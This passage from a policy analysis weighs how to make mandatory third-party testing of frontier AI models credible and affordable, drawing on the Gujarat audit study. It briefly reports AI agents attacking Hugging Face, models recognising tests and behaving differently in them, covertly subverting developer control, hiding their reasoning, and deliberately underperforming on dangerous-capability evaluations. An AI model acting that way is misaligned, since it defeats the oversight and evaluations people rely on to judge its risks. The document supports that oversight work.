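The draft bill's rule on pay prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but the evaluator can still lose future work over a harsh one. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the evaluator $2 million in expected income, even though the fee for the report is fixed. The auditors in Gujarat made their reports more favorable for the same reason.

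The FRONTIER Act relies on licences and reputation. Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for private regulators that compete under government supervision. He argues that verifiers will work carefully because they have a track record to protect and can lose their licences for biased or shoddy assessments.

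King adds that no developer wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or expensive. This is both reassuring and concerning, because careful tests are often slow and expensive. Plants in Gujarat also shopped for auditors on price, and the threat of losing a certificate did not keep auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence that more accurate auditors there could charge more, so reputation had some effect. They think reputation works better in concentrated markets, but add that recent American experience shows it is not enough without supervision. The FRONTIER Act would be stronger if the government regularly repeated some of the verifiers' work.

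Anthropic's June framework comes closest to the Gujarat reform because it combines random assignment with pooled funding, though it offers both only as possibilities. It also proposes rating evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. A well-argued report can still miss a capability, so the ratings would be more useful if they also took into account the results of later retests.

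Some critics want stronger rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. King supports the FRONTIER Act but objects that a company with no revenue yet could spend well over $10 billion on AI without needing a licensed verifier. He would require a verifier for any company that met either the spending or the revenue threshold. Khan argues that, with so few leading developers, having the government do the testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Anthropic's framework also says that government evaluators might eventually replace private ones.

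Others think compulsory evaluation would go too far. CNBC reports that President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and is unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy. Khan, who does not oppose testing, warns that mandatory evaluations and audits could act as a tollbooth for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. Her objection depends on who pays. A fund that charged companies in proportion to their revenue would lower the cost for start-ups and stop evaluators from depending on a single client. The largest contributors should not control the fund, though, because they could then pressure every evaluator at once.

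### When a published negative is credible

A published finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is credible to the extent that the report would have been different if the model had the capability. This depends on how sensitive the test is and whether the developer would have published a positive result.

The particulate readings from Gujarat show how little can be learned from a report that would have been much the same whether or not the plant complied. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, when 59% actually did. Even if every reported violation was real, 52 of every 93 plants with a clean report were breaking the limit, so a clean report lowered the probability of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

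A very good AI test can lose most of its value in the same way. In an earlier example with a base rate of 40%, a negative result from a test with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate lowered the probability of danger to about 3.4%. If the developer suppresses half of its positive results, a published negative lowers the probability only to about 26%. Readers would learn more from a test with 60% sensitivity if the developer always published the results.

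Some company reports meet this test better than others. OpenAI's numerical thresholds for GPT-6 Astra's biology tests let readers see how a higher or lower score would have changed the report. Anthropic's negative finding on new biological weapons for Claude Opus 5.5 relied more on judgement. That judgement may be correct, but outsiders would find it harder to say what evidence would have reversed it.

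Anthropic's automated biology tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 were apparently all older than the model. If the model had gained a new skill that none of them covered, the scores would not have shown it.

METR was more open about the weakness of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can see that METR based its conclusion on other evidence, so they are less likely to trust it too much.

Anthropic's framework contains a useful standard for risk reports. Under it, readers of the public version should be able to reach an overall conclusion about the risk similar to the one they would reach with all the company's information. Redactions make it hard to check whether a report meets this standard. Under OpenAI's blueprint, Khan notes, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to withhold. She recommends giving a regulator the full version in confidence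 and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions.

Outside reviews can help fill the gap. METR has carried out several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier report and has started reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report.

A favourable review is more credible if the evaluator could have published an unfavourable one. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three levels of access at Anthropic. SecureBio is at the lowest, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the two higher levels, including METR, can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Praise from METR is therefore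 stronger evidence than equally warm praise from SecureBio, even if both evaluators are honest.

Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research with OpenAI that showed this.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access". Until then, outside evaluators had often seen only the finished model shortly before release.

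Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. The tests also miss risks that depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo Research had an interest in making this case because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator. However, a test of the final model can't prevent damage that an earlier version does inside the company.

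Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than the $112 million estimated earlier for testing 40 models. That much money can pay for a lot of testing, but it doesn't make the evaluator independent.

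Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that supports this concern. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

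Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to one person familiar with the talks. In October it gave six METR staff access to its systems, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main terms |
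|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams; no company veto |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological part of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
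| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

At Anthropic, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Six people could still investigate a few important claims well, but their silence on everything else wouldn't mean they approved of it.

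OpenAI's programme has drawn stronger criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR via Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, which could deter people who want to report a problem privately.

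OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. He questions Goodfire's role, which he compares to contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

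Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows how publication rules affect credibility. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

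Readers can learn from such a refusal. Suppose OpenAI refuses to confirm 80% of damaging statements and 20% of harmless ones that involve trade secrets. A refusal then quadruples the odds that the statement was damaging. If OpenAI refuses both kinds equally often, a refusal doesn't change those odds.

Apollo Research will examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not elicit such behaviour, that it has not happened in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Claims like these fit the definition of credibility because each could turn out to be false. If models could hide their reasoning, for example, finding no subversion in tests or internal use would be much weaker evidence that it does not occur.

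Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even good assessments may achieve little if companies ignore them when making decisions. OpenAI's four assessors will also concentrate on behaviour and safeguards, not on whether a model can help make a weapon. Their work is still relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations, since a model that works against its developer might deliberately underperform on them. But it cannot replace those evaluations, and the programme is voluntary, so it does not cover developers that decline to take part.

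### Trust after many negative results

A long run of negative test results can damage trust in two opposite ways. People may decide that the tests are a formality every model passes, or that the warnings that justified the tests were false because the danger never appeared.

Under Gujarat's old audit system, the regulator gave most audits only a routine review because it did not believe them. Companies went to court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports. They lost, but their case shows that inspections nobody uses can weaken support for requiring inspections.

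Defenders of AI testing can reply that a working early filter should produce mostly negative results. Suppose that 40 models cross a compute threshold, each with an independent 2% chance of having the capability being tested for, and that the test makes no errors. The chance that all 40 results are negative is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so 40 negatives in a row would not be surprising.

If 2% of models had a dangerous capability, 40 negative results in a row would be slight evidence against the test, because a useless test that always came back negative would produce the same run every time. Someone who initially thought a perfect test and a useless one equally likely should now put the probability that the test is useless at about 69%. If 10% of models had the capability, a perfect test would produce 40 negatives only about 1.5% of the time, so the run would be strong evidence of a problem.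 Defenders of the test can therefore plausibly attribute the run to an absence of dangerous models only if such models are rare among those tested.

A complete absence of reported alarms can be suspicious even if every model is harmless. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise two false alarms on average across 40 harmless models, and would raise none only about 13% of the time. If no alarm is ever reported, the test may have an unusually low false-alarm rate, or someone may be explaining alarms away before publication. Occasionally planting a hidden skill in a model would help show whether the test works without waiting for a real danger.

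A developer's warning that its model could help to make a weapon can be correct even if no attack follows, because safeguards may have prevented an attack or nobody may have tried. If an unprotected capable model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, as in an earlier example, no disaster would follow a correct warning 999 times out of 1,000. People often overlook this when they conclude that warnings were false. Developers can reduce the confusion by stating what they found, what they could not rule out, and what later evidence would lead them to withdraw the warning.

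## Ways to reduce the burden, and what each gives up

A regulator can make a testing duty cheaper by testing fewer models or spending less on each test. It helps to compare designs by how much they save and how many additional dangerous models they miss.

### A cheap test before the expensive one

In staged testing, every covered model takes a cheap screening test, and only the models it flags take the full test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 models cross the compute threshold and two of them have a dangerous capability. The full test costs 5 units per model and detects the capability in 60% of the models that have it. Giving it to all 100 models costs 500 units and finds, on average, 1.2 of the two models with the capability.

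The screening test costs 0.1 per model, detects 90% of capable models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. Screening 100 models costs 10 and flags, on average, 1.8 capable models and 19.6 harmless ones. Giving those 21.4 models the full test costs 107 and identifies 60% of the 1.8 capable models, or 1.08. Staging therefore cuts the total cost from 500 to 117, but misses an average of 0.12 more capable models per batch of 100, or about one more capable model in every eight batches.

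| Design | Cost | Capable models found, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full test for all 100 | 500 | 1.20 |
| Screening first | 117 | 1.08 |
| More cautious screening (98% sensitivity, flags 50% of harmless models) | 265 | 1.18 |
| Outdated screening (98% sensitivity, flags 90% of harmless models) | 461 | 1.18 |
| Full test for 23 models chosen at random | 115 | 0.28 |

Finding a capable model is worth 950, using the earlier values of 1,000 for the harm from an unprotected capable model and 50 for safeguards. Screening first therefore saves 383 and gives up about 114. The more cautious version costs 148 more than ordinary screening and gains only about 91, but it would be better if the harm were 2,000. False alarms in the full test strengthen the case for screening, because screening reduces the number of harmless models that reach the full test.

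Screening works here because it separates the models into two groups with very different risks. About 8.4% of the flagged models are capable, compared with 0.25% of the others. In the earlier calculation, a full test like this one was worth running only when a model's chance of being capable was between about 1.3% and 10%, so it makes sense for the flagged models but not for the others.

The figure of 1.08 assumes that the two tests make independent errors. If the full test would also have missed every capable model that the screening test misses, staging finds 1.2 capable models, the same as full testing. If the full test would have caught all of those models, staging finds 1.0.

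A shared blind spot therefore makes staging look harmless, but an average of 0.8 of the two capable models still go undetected. It also makes the screening test's sensitivity hard to check. A regulator usually learns that a model was capable because the full test caught it, and if the overlap is complete, the screening test would have flagged all of those models. Its sensitivity would then appear to be 100% when it is actually 90%. A shared blind spot would also reduce the benefit of running both tests on every model. If a positive on either test counted, the two together would miss an average of 0.08 capable models with independent errors and 0.2 with a shared blind spot.

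### Staged testing at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposed testing in two stages. Companies would first run a very fast automated test that covered many risks and was biased towards avoiding false negatives. If it found a possible problem, a more thorough test would follow, probably with human experts trying to draw out the capability. Anthropic wanted the compulsory tests to be few and narrowly defined, because it worried that an accurate but difficult testing system would favour rich companies.

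Anthropic has not withdrawn the idea, but the developer duties proposed in its June 2026 framework do not include it. Anthropic now wants every covered developer to test for all four risks listed in the framework and to engage an outside evaluator, whether or not a first test has found anything. The framework covers only large companies, which can afford this more easily.

OpenAI adopted a similar split in April 2025. Under its Preparedness Framework, it runs automated "Scalable Evaluations" on every covered model, each with a preset score that indicates a possible dangerous capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, or ask for a "Deep Dive", which might involve expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or outside evaluators. The group can ask for a Deep Dive even if the automated scores are low.

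OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs tests that keep up. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* quotes Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, as saying that automation had helped strike "a good balance". He was responsible for the system, and he made the comment shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its testing time.

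OpenAI still appears to use the split, though that may change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September OpenAI applied indicative scores to GPT-6 Astra.

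Automated tests can underestimate what a model is able to do. OpenAI's framework acknowledges this by treating any single attempt to elicit a capability as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a safety decision needs an upper bound. The objection applies especially to a screening test, because a model that passes gets no further examination. A developer can leave a margin for error by setting the cut-off well below the dangerous level, but this flags more harmless models.

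The margin gets more expensive as models improve, because the screening test flags more of them. Astra, for example, passed three of OpenAI's four biology tests for the High level. A screening test that flags nearly every new model saves almost nothing. In the table, one that flags 90% of harmless models reduces the total cost only from 500 to 461. Someone therefore has to keep building harder screening tests, and the figure of 0.1 leaves out that recurring cost.

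### Exemptions for similar models

A developer often releases a small, cheap model beside a larger one. If the larger model has passed a full evaluation and the small one is weaker in every relevant way, a second full evaluation will probably find nothing. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) reduces the duty in such cases. It sets out the conditions in two steps, and a developer must meet them separately for each risk.

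The developer first needs a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published or have had its risks found acceptable in a full assessment, with its report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this if the model is the developer's own, or if it is another company's and the developer has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. There must also be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

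The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
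- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

Suppose a company releases a small model a month after a large one that has completed the full process. The small model scores lower on every benchmark for biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation. On a cyber benchmark, it scores 53% and the large model 50%, with a margin of error of one point. The company can claim the exemption for the first three risks. For cyber, it must either show that the three extra points add no material risk or arrange an outside evaluation. If an outside evaluation costs $350,000 per risk area, as assumed earlier,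 the three exemptions save $1.05 million.

The answer changes if the company publishes the small model's weights but keeps the large model behind filters on its own servers. Users could then remove the small model's safeguards, so lower benchmark scores alone would not satisfy the third condition.

The exemption mainly removes outside scrutiny. Normally, qualified independent evaluators must test the model before release, and others must get free access afterwards, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. A "similarly safe" model needs neither for the exempt risk. The developer must still do its own assessment, so the exemption reduces the burden less than its name might suggest.

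A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it can't find any. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking releases, but the models most in need of rare expertise could be the ones that go without an outside test.

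Under the Code, outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and they can't depend on the developer financially. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. An evaluation team also needs enough computation to repeat its runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs or refusals that lower the score.

Between full assessments, the Code requires lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, which do not have to meet those standards. The developer chooses when to run them and must justify its choice. It could run one after each doubling of training compute, for example, or whenever the model gets a new tool. A worrying result should lead to a broader or deeper assessment, but the Code sets no score at which this must happen, so the developer decides which results are worrying enough.

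### When one comparison rests on another

Comparisons become risky when developers chain them. Suppose model A has a full evaluation and scores 45% on a test with an indicative threshold of 54%. The developer treats model B, at 47%, as similar to A, model C, at 49%, as similar to B, and so on. Each two-point gain looks minor, but the fifth successor scores 55%, above the threshold, without having had an outside evaluation.

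The Code seems to limit this, because a reference model that is new to the market must have completed the full process, and an exempt model has skipped part of it. However, the Code doesn't expressly forbid using an exempt model as a reference, and a company might argue that it completed every step the Code required. A rule that developers may compare a new model only with one that had a full evaluation would remove the ambiguity. In the example, the company would then have to compare the fifth successor with A and explain a gain of ten points.

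Even a single comparison carries over any mistake in the original evaluation. If the evaluators missed a capability in model A, developers could rely on the same false negative for ten weaker models. The Code also accepts as references some older models that never went through its full process.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped. During that time, customers could still be using the developer's model even though the evidence for it no longer holds. A shorter deadline would be safer if the reference model turned out to be dangerous, and a longer one would do little harm if the only problem was missing paperwork.

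OpenAI's 2025 framework has a looser rule. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless it is significantly more capable. OpenAI can find that out only by running at least a light test.

### Raising the threshold after clean results

Raising the compute threshold exempts whole groups of models from mandatory testing. Transformer argued for this because once the first models above a threshold turn out to be harmless, the regulator can move on to larger ones.

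In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced. They asked the European Commission to consider updating the threshold, to add criteria based on capability, and to give developers a quick and reliable way to show that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the strictest group.

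If 40 models cross the old threshold in a year and only 12 cross the new one, 28 fewer models need testing. At the earlier price of $2.8 million per model, that would save $78.4 million.

But a clean result applies only to models made with the methods of the time. Suppose the largest tested model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and was harmless, and the dangerous capability would have required 8 × 10^25. The regulator raises the threshold to 5 × 10^25. If better algorithms halve the compute required every nine months, as in the estimate cited earlier, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP can have the capability nine months later, and nobody has to test it.

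The results may also be clean because the tests missed the capability. If three models all have it and each test detects it 60% of the time, all three tests would miss it 6.4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 40% of the time if they all fail on the same cases. Raising the threshold on such evidence is worse than clearing three models by mistake, because it also exempts later models that a better test might have caught.

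A regulator could keep most of the savings by screening the 28 exempt models. If a screening test costs 2% of a full one and flags a fifth of the models, as in the staged example, screening and the follow-up tests would cost about $17 million. The regulator would still save about $61 million and have some chance of noticing when an old danger reached cheaper models. The regulator should also be able to lower the threshold again, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow.

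### Random inspection

In random inspection, the regulator tests only a sample of models. This is a poor way to find rare dangers, as the 23 randomly chosen models in the staged example show.

Random inspection checks developers' behavior better when they can't predict who will be inspected. The threat of a retest and a fine can give them a reason to test properly, as the previous section showed. Inspectors can also check models below the compute threshold, where no other part of the scheme would find a dangerous one.

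A small sample gives little reassurance, however. Suppose that 5% of the models below the threshold have a dangerous capability and the inspectors' test detects it 60% of the time. Each inspection has a 3% chance of finding such a model. Twenty inspections would all come back negative 54% of the time, and even 100 would do so about 5% of the time. If the test gives no false alarms, 100 clean inspections would be fairly good evidence that the share is below 5%, but at 5 each they would cost 500.

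Inspecting records is much cheaper than repeating tests. According to Samwald and colleagues, the Code requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. If a broken tool spoiled 10% of the attempts, five random samples would include at least one spoiled attempt 41% of the time, and 30 would 96% of the time.

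These samples can reveal a careless evaluation, but not an approach the evaluators never thought to try. The developer also draws the samples. The check would be stronger if the AI Office waited until the evaluation was over and then chose which records to see from a complete numbered list.

### Shared government facilities

Governments could build secure laboratories, computers and tests for many developers to share. In 2024 Anthropic called for more money for the US government's standards agency and suggested using the Department of Energy's supercomputers to test AI. It pointed out that some tests involve classified information, so only certain governments can run them. Biological and nuclear tests are therefore the most obvious use for a shared facility, since a small developer can't reasonably be expected to build a classified laboratory for one model.

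Sharing tests saves the most money on building them. If ten developers each spend $2 million building their own, they spend $20 million in total. A shared set that cost $4 million, twice as much as a private one, would still save $16 million. Developers and evaluators could also compare models more easily, because they would test every model on the same tasks.

But as with a single compulsory software system, every test could then miss the same capabilities. Outside evaluators with different methods would reduce this risk, but they would also reduce the saving. A single facility holding several companies' models without their safeguards would also be a very attractive target for thieves.

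Queues are another problem, since companies often release models at about the same time. If five developers each send one model for tests in four risk areas, the facility has 20 evaluations to run. With three teams and four weeks per evaluation, the last result arrives after 28 weeks. The government can buy more computers quickly, but it may struggle to hire more teams. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They recommended faster recruitment and, following the British example, much higher pay than government usually offers.

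### Reports on the whole company

A law can also require periodic reports on all of a company's models instead of a full report for every release. Anthropic proposes requiring a report at least every six months, and more often if progress speeds up. Each report would cover every model a company offers to the public and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. For each listed risk, the company would describe what its models can do, how they could cause harm, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains.

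Between reports, a developer would publish a system card for a generally available model only if the model was materially more capable in one of the risk areas than any the developer had released before, or had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. A cheaper version of an existing model would often need neither a new card nor a separate report.

Suppose a company makes 12 releases a year, three of which are materially more capable than their predecessors. Full evaluations of all 12 in four risk areas would cost $16.8 million at the earlier price. If the law required full evaluations only for the three stronger releases, they would cost $4.2 million. Two company-wide reports at an assumed $500,000 each would bring the total to $5.2 million, less than a third of the original cost.

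These reports can also cover the risks that arise from several models together or from internal use, which tests of single models would miss.

The weakness is the time between reports. If releases are spread evenly, a model is out for an average of three months before the next six-monthly report. OpenAI's releases of July, September and November 2026 would all have fallen between a report at the end of June and one at the end of December. System cards would cover these months only where the developer recognised that a model was materially more capable, and a developer that ran weak tests might conclude in good faith that it wasn't.

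The EU's Code combines reports on individual models with updates every six months for a company's most capable models. A company can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. It must update the report early if new tools, further training or a serious incident undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. This costs more than updating only on a fixed schedule, but it covers many changes that such a schedule would miss.

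### Safeguards without waiting for a result

A regulator could waive some tests by requiring precautionary safeguards for every model likely to have a dangerous capability. The earlier calculation of when this is cheaper than testing treated each model's safeguards as a new expense, but a company can often reuse its filters and monitoring. OpenAI expects that most releases may need few new safeguards, and its framework covers a new release only if the release could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not already address.

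Reuse can make a test almost worthless for deciding whether to apply safeguards. If reuse lowers the cost of safeguards from 50 to 10, the imperfect test is worth its price of 5 only when the probability is between about 0.9% and 1.1%. Above that range, the developer should apply the safeguards without testing. The developer would still need tests for more serious capabilities that those safeguards can't handle.

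OpenAI's treatment of Astra comes close to this design, although preliminary tests prompted it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical cyber capability. Without waiting for a final classification, it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and used isolated test environments, tighter network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more evaluations and 25 days under these precautions, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

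The company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computation, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If monitoring added the same share to a computing bill of $100 million, it would cost $20 million, about seven times the $2.8 million assumed earlier for a year of tests. Default safeguards therefore make most sense when the danger is likely or the company has already built the protection. They could easily cost more than the tests they replace if they were applied to every model above a low compute threshold.

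Without a test, the regulator knows less about the model and can't tell whether the safeguards are stronger than necessary or too weak for what the model can do. Open-weight developers have little use for this option.

The table matches each design with the problem it addresses and the one it leaves.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Staged testing | Full tests of many harmless models | Models that the screening test misses, and screening tests that become too easy |
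| Exemption for similar models | Repeated outside tests of weaker versions | Inherited mistakes and gradual drift through chained comparisons |
| Lighter-touch evaluations | Full assessments after every change | Developer decides which results justify a closer look |
| Rising compute threshold | A workload that grows every year | Known dangers in cheaper models |
| Random inspection | Careless or dishonest testing | Most rare dangers remain outside the sample |
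| Shared government facilities | Duplicate tests and costly secure laboratories | Queues, a common blind spot and a target for theft |
| Company-wide reports | Paperwork for each release, and risks from several models together | New dangers between reports |
| Safeguards by default | Delay and unclear test results | Costly protection for harmless models, and little use for open weights |
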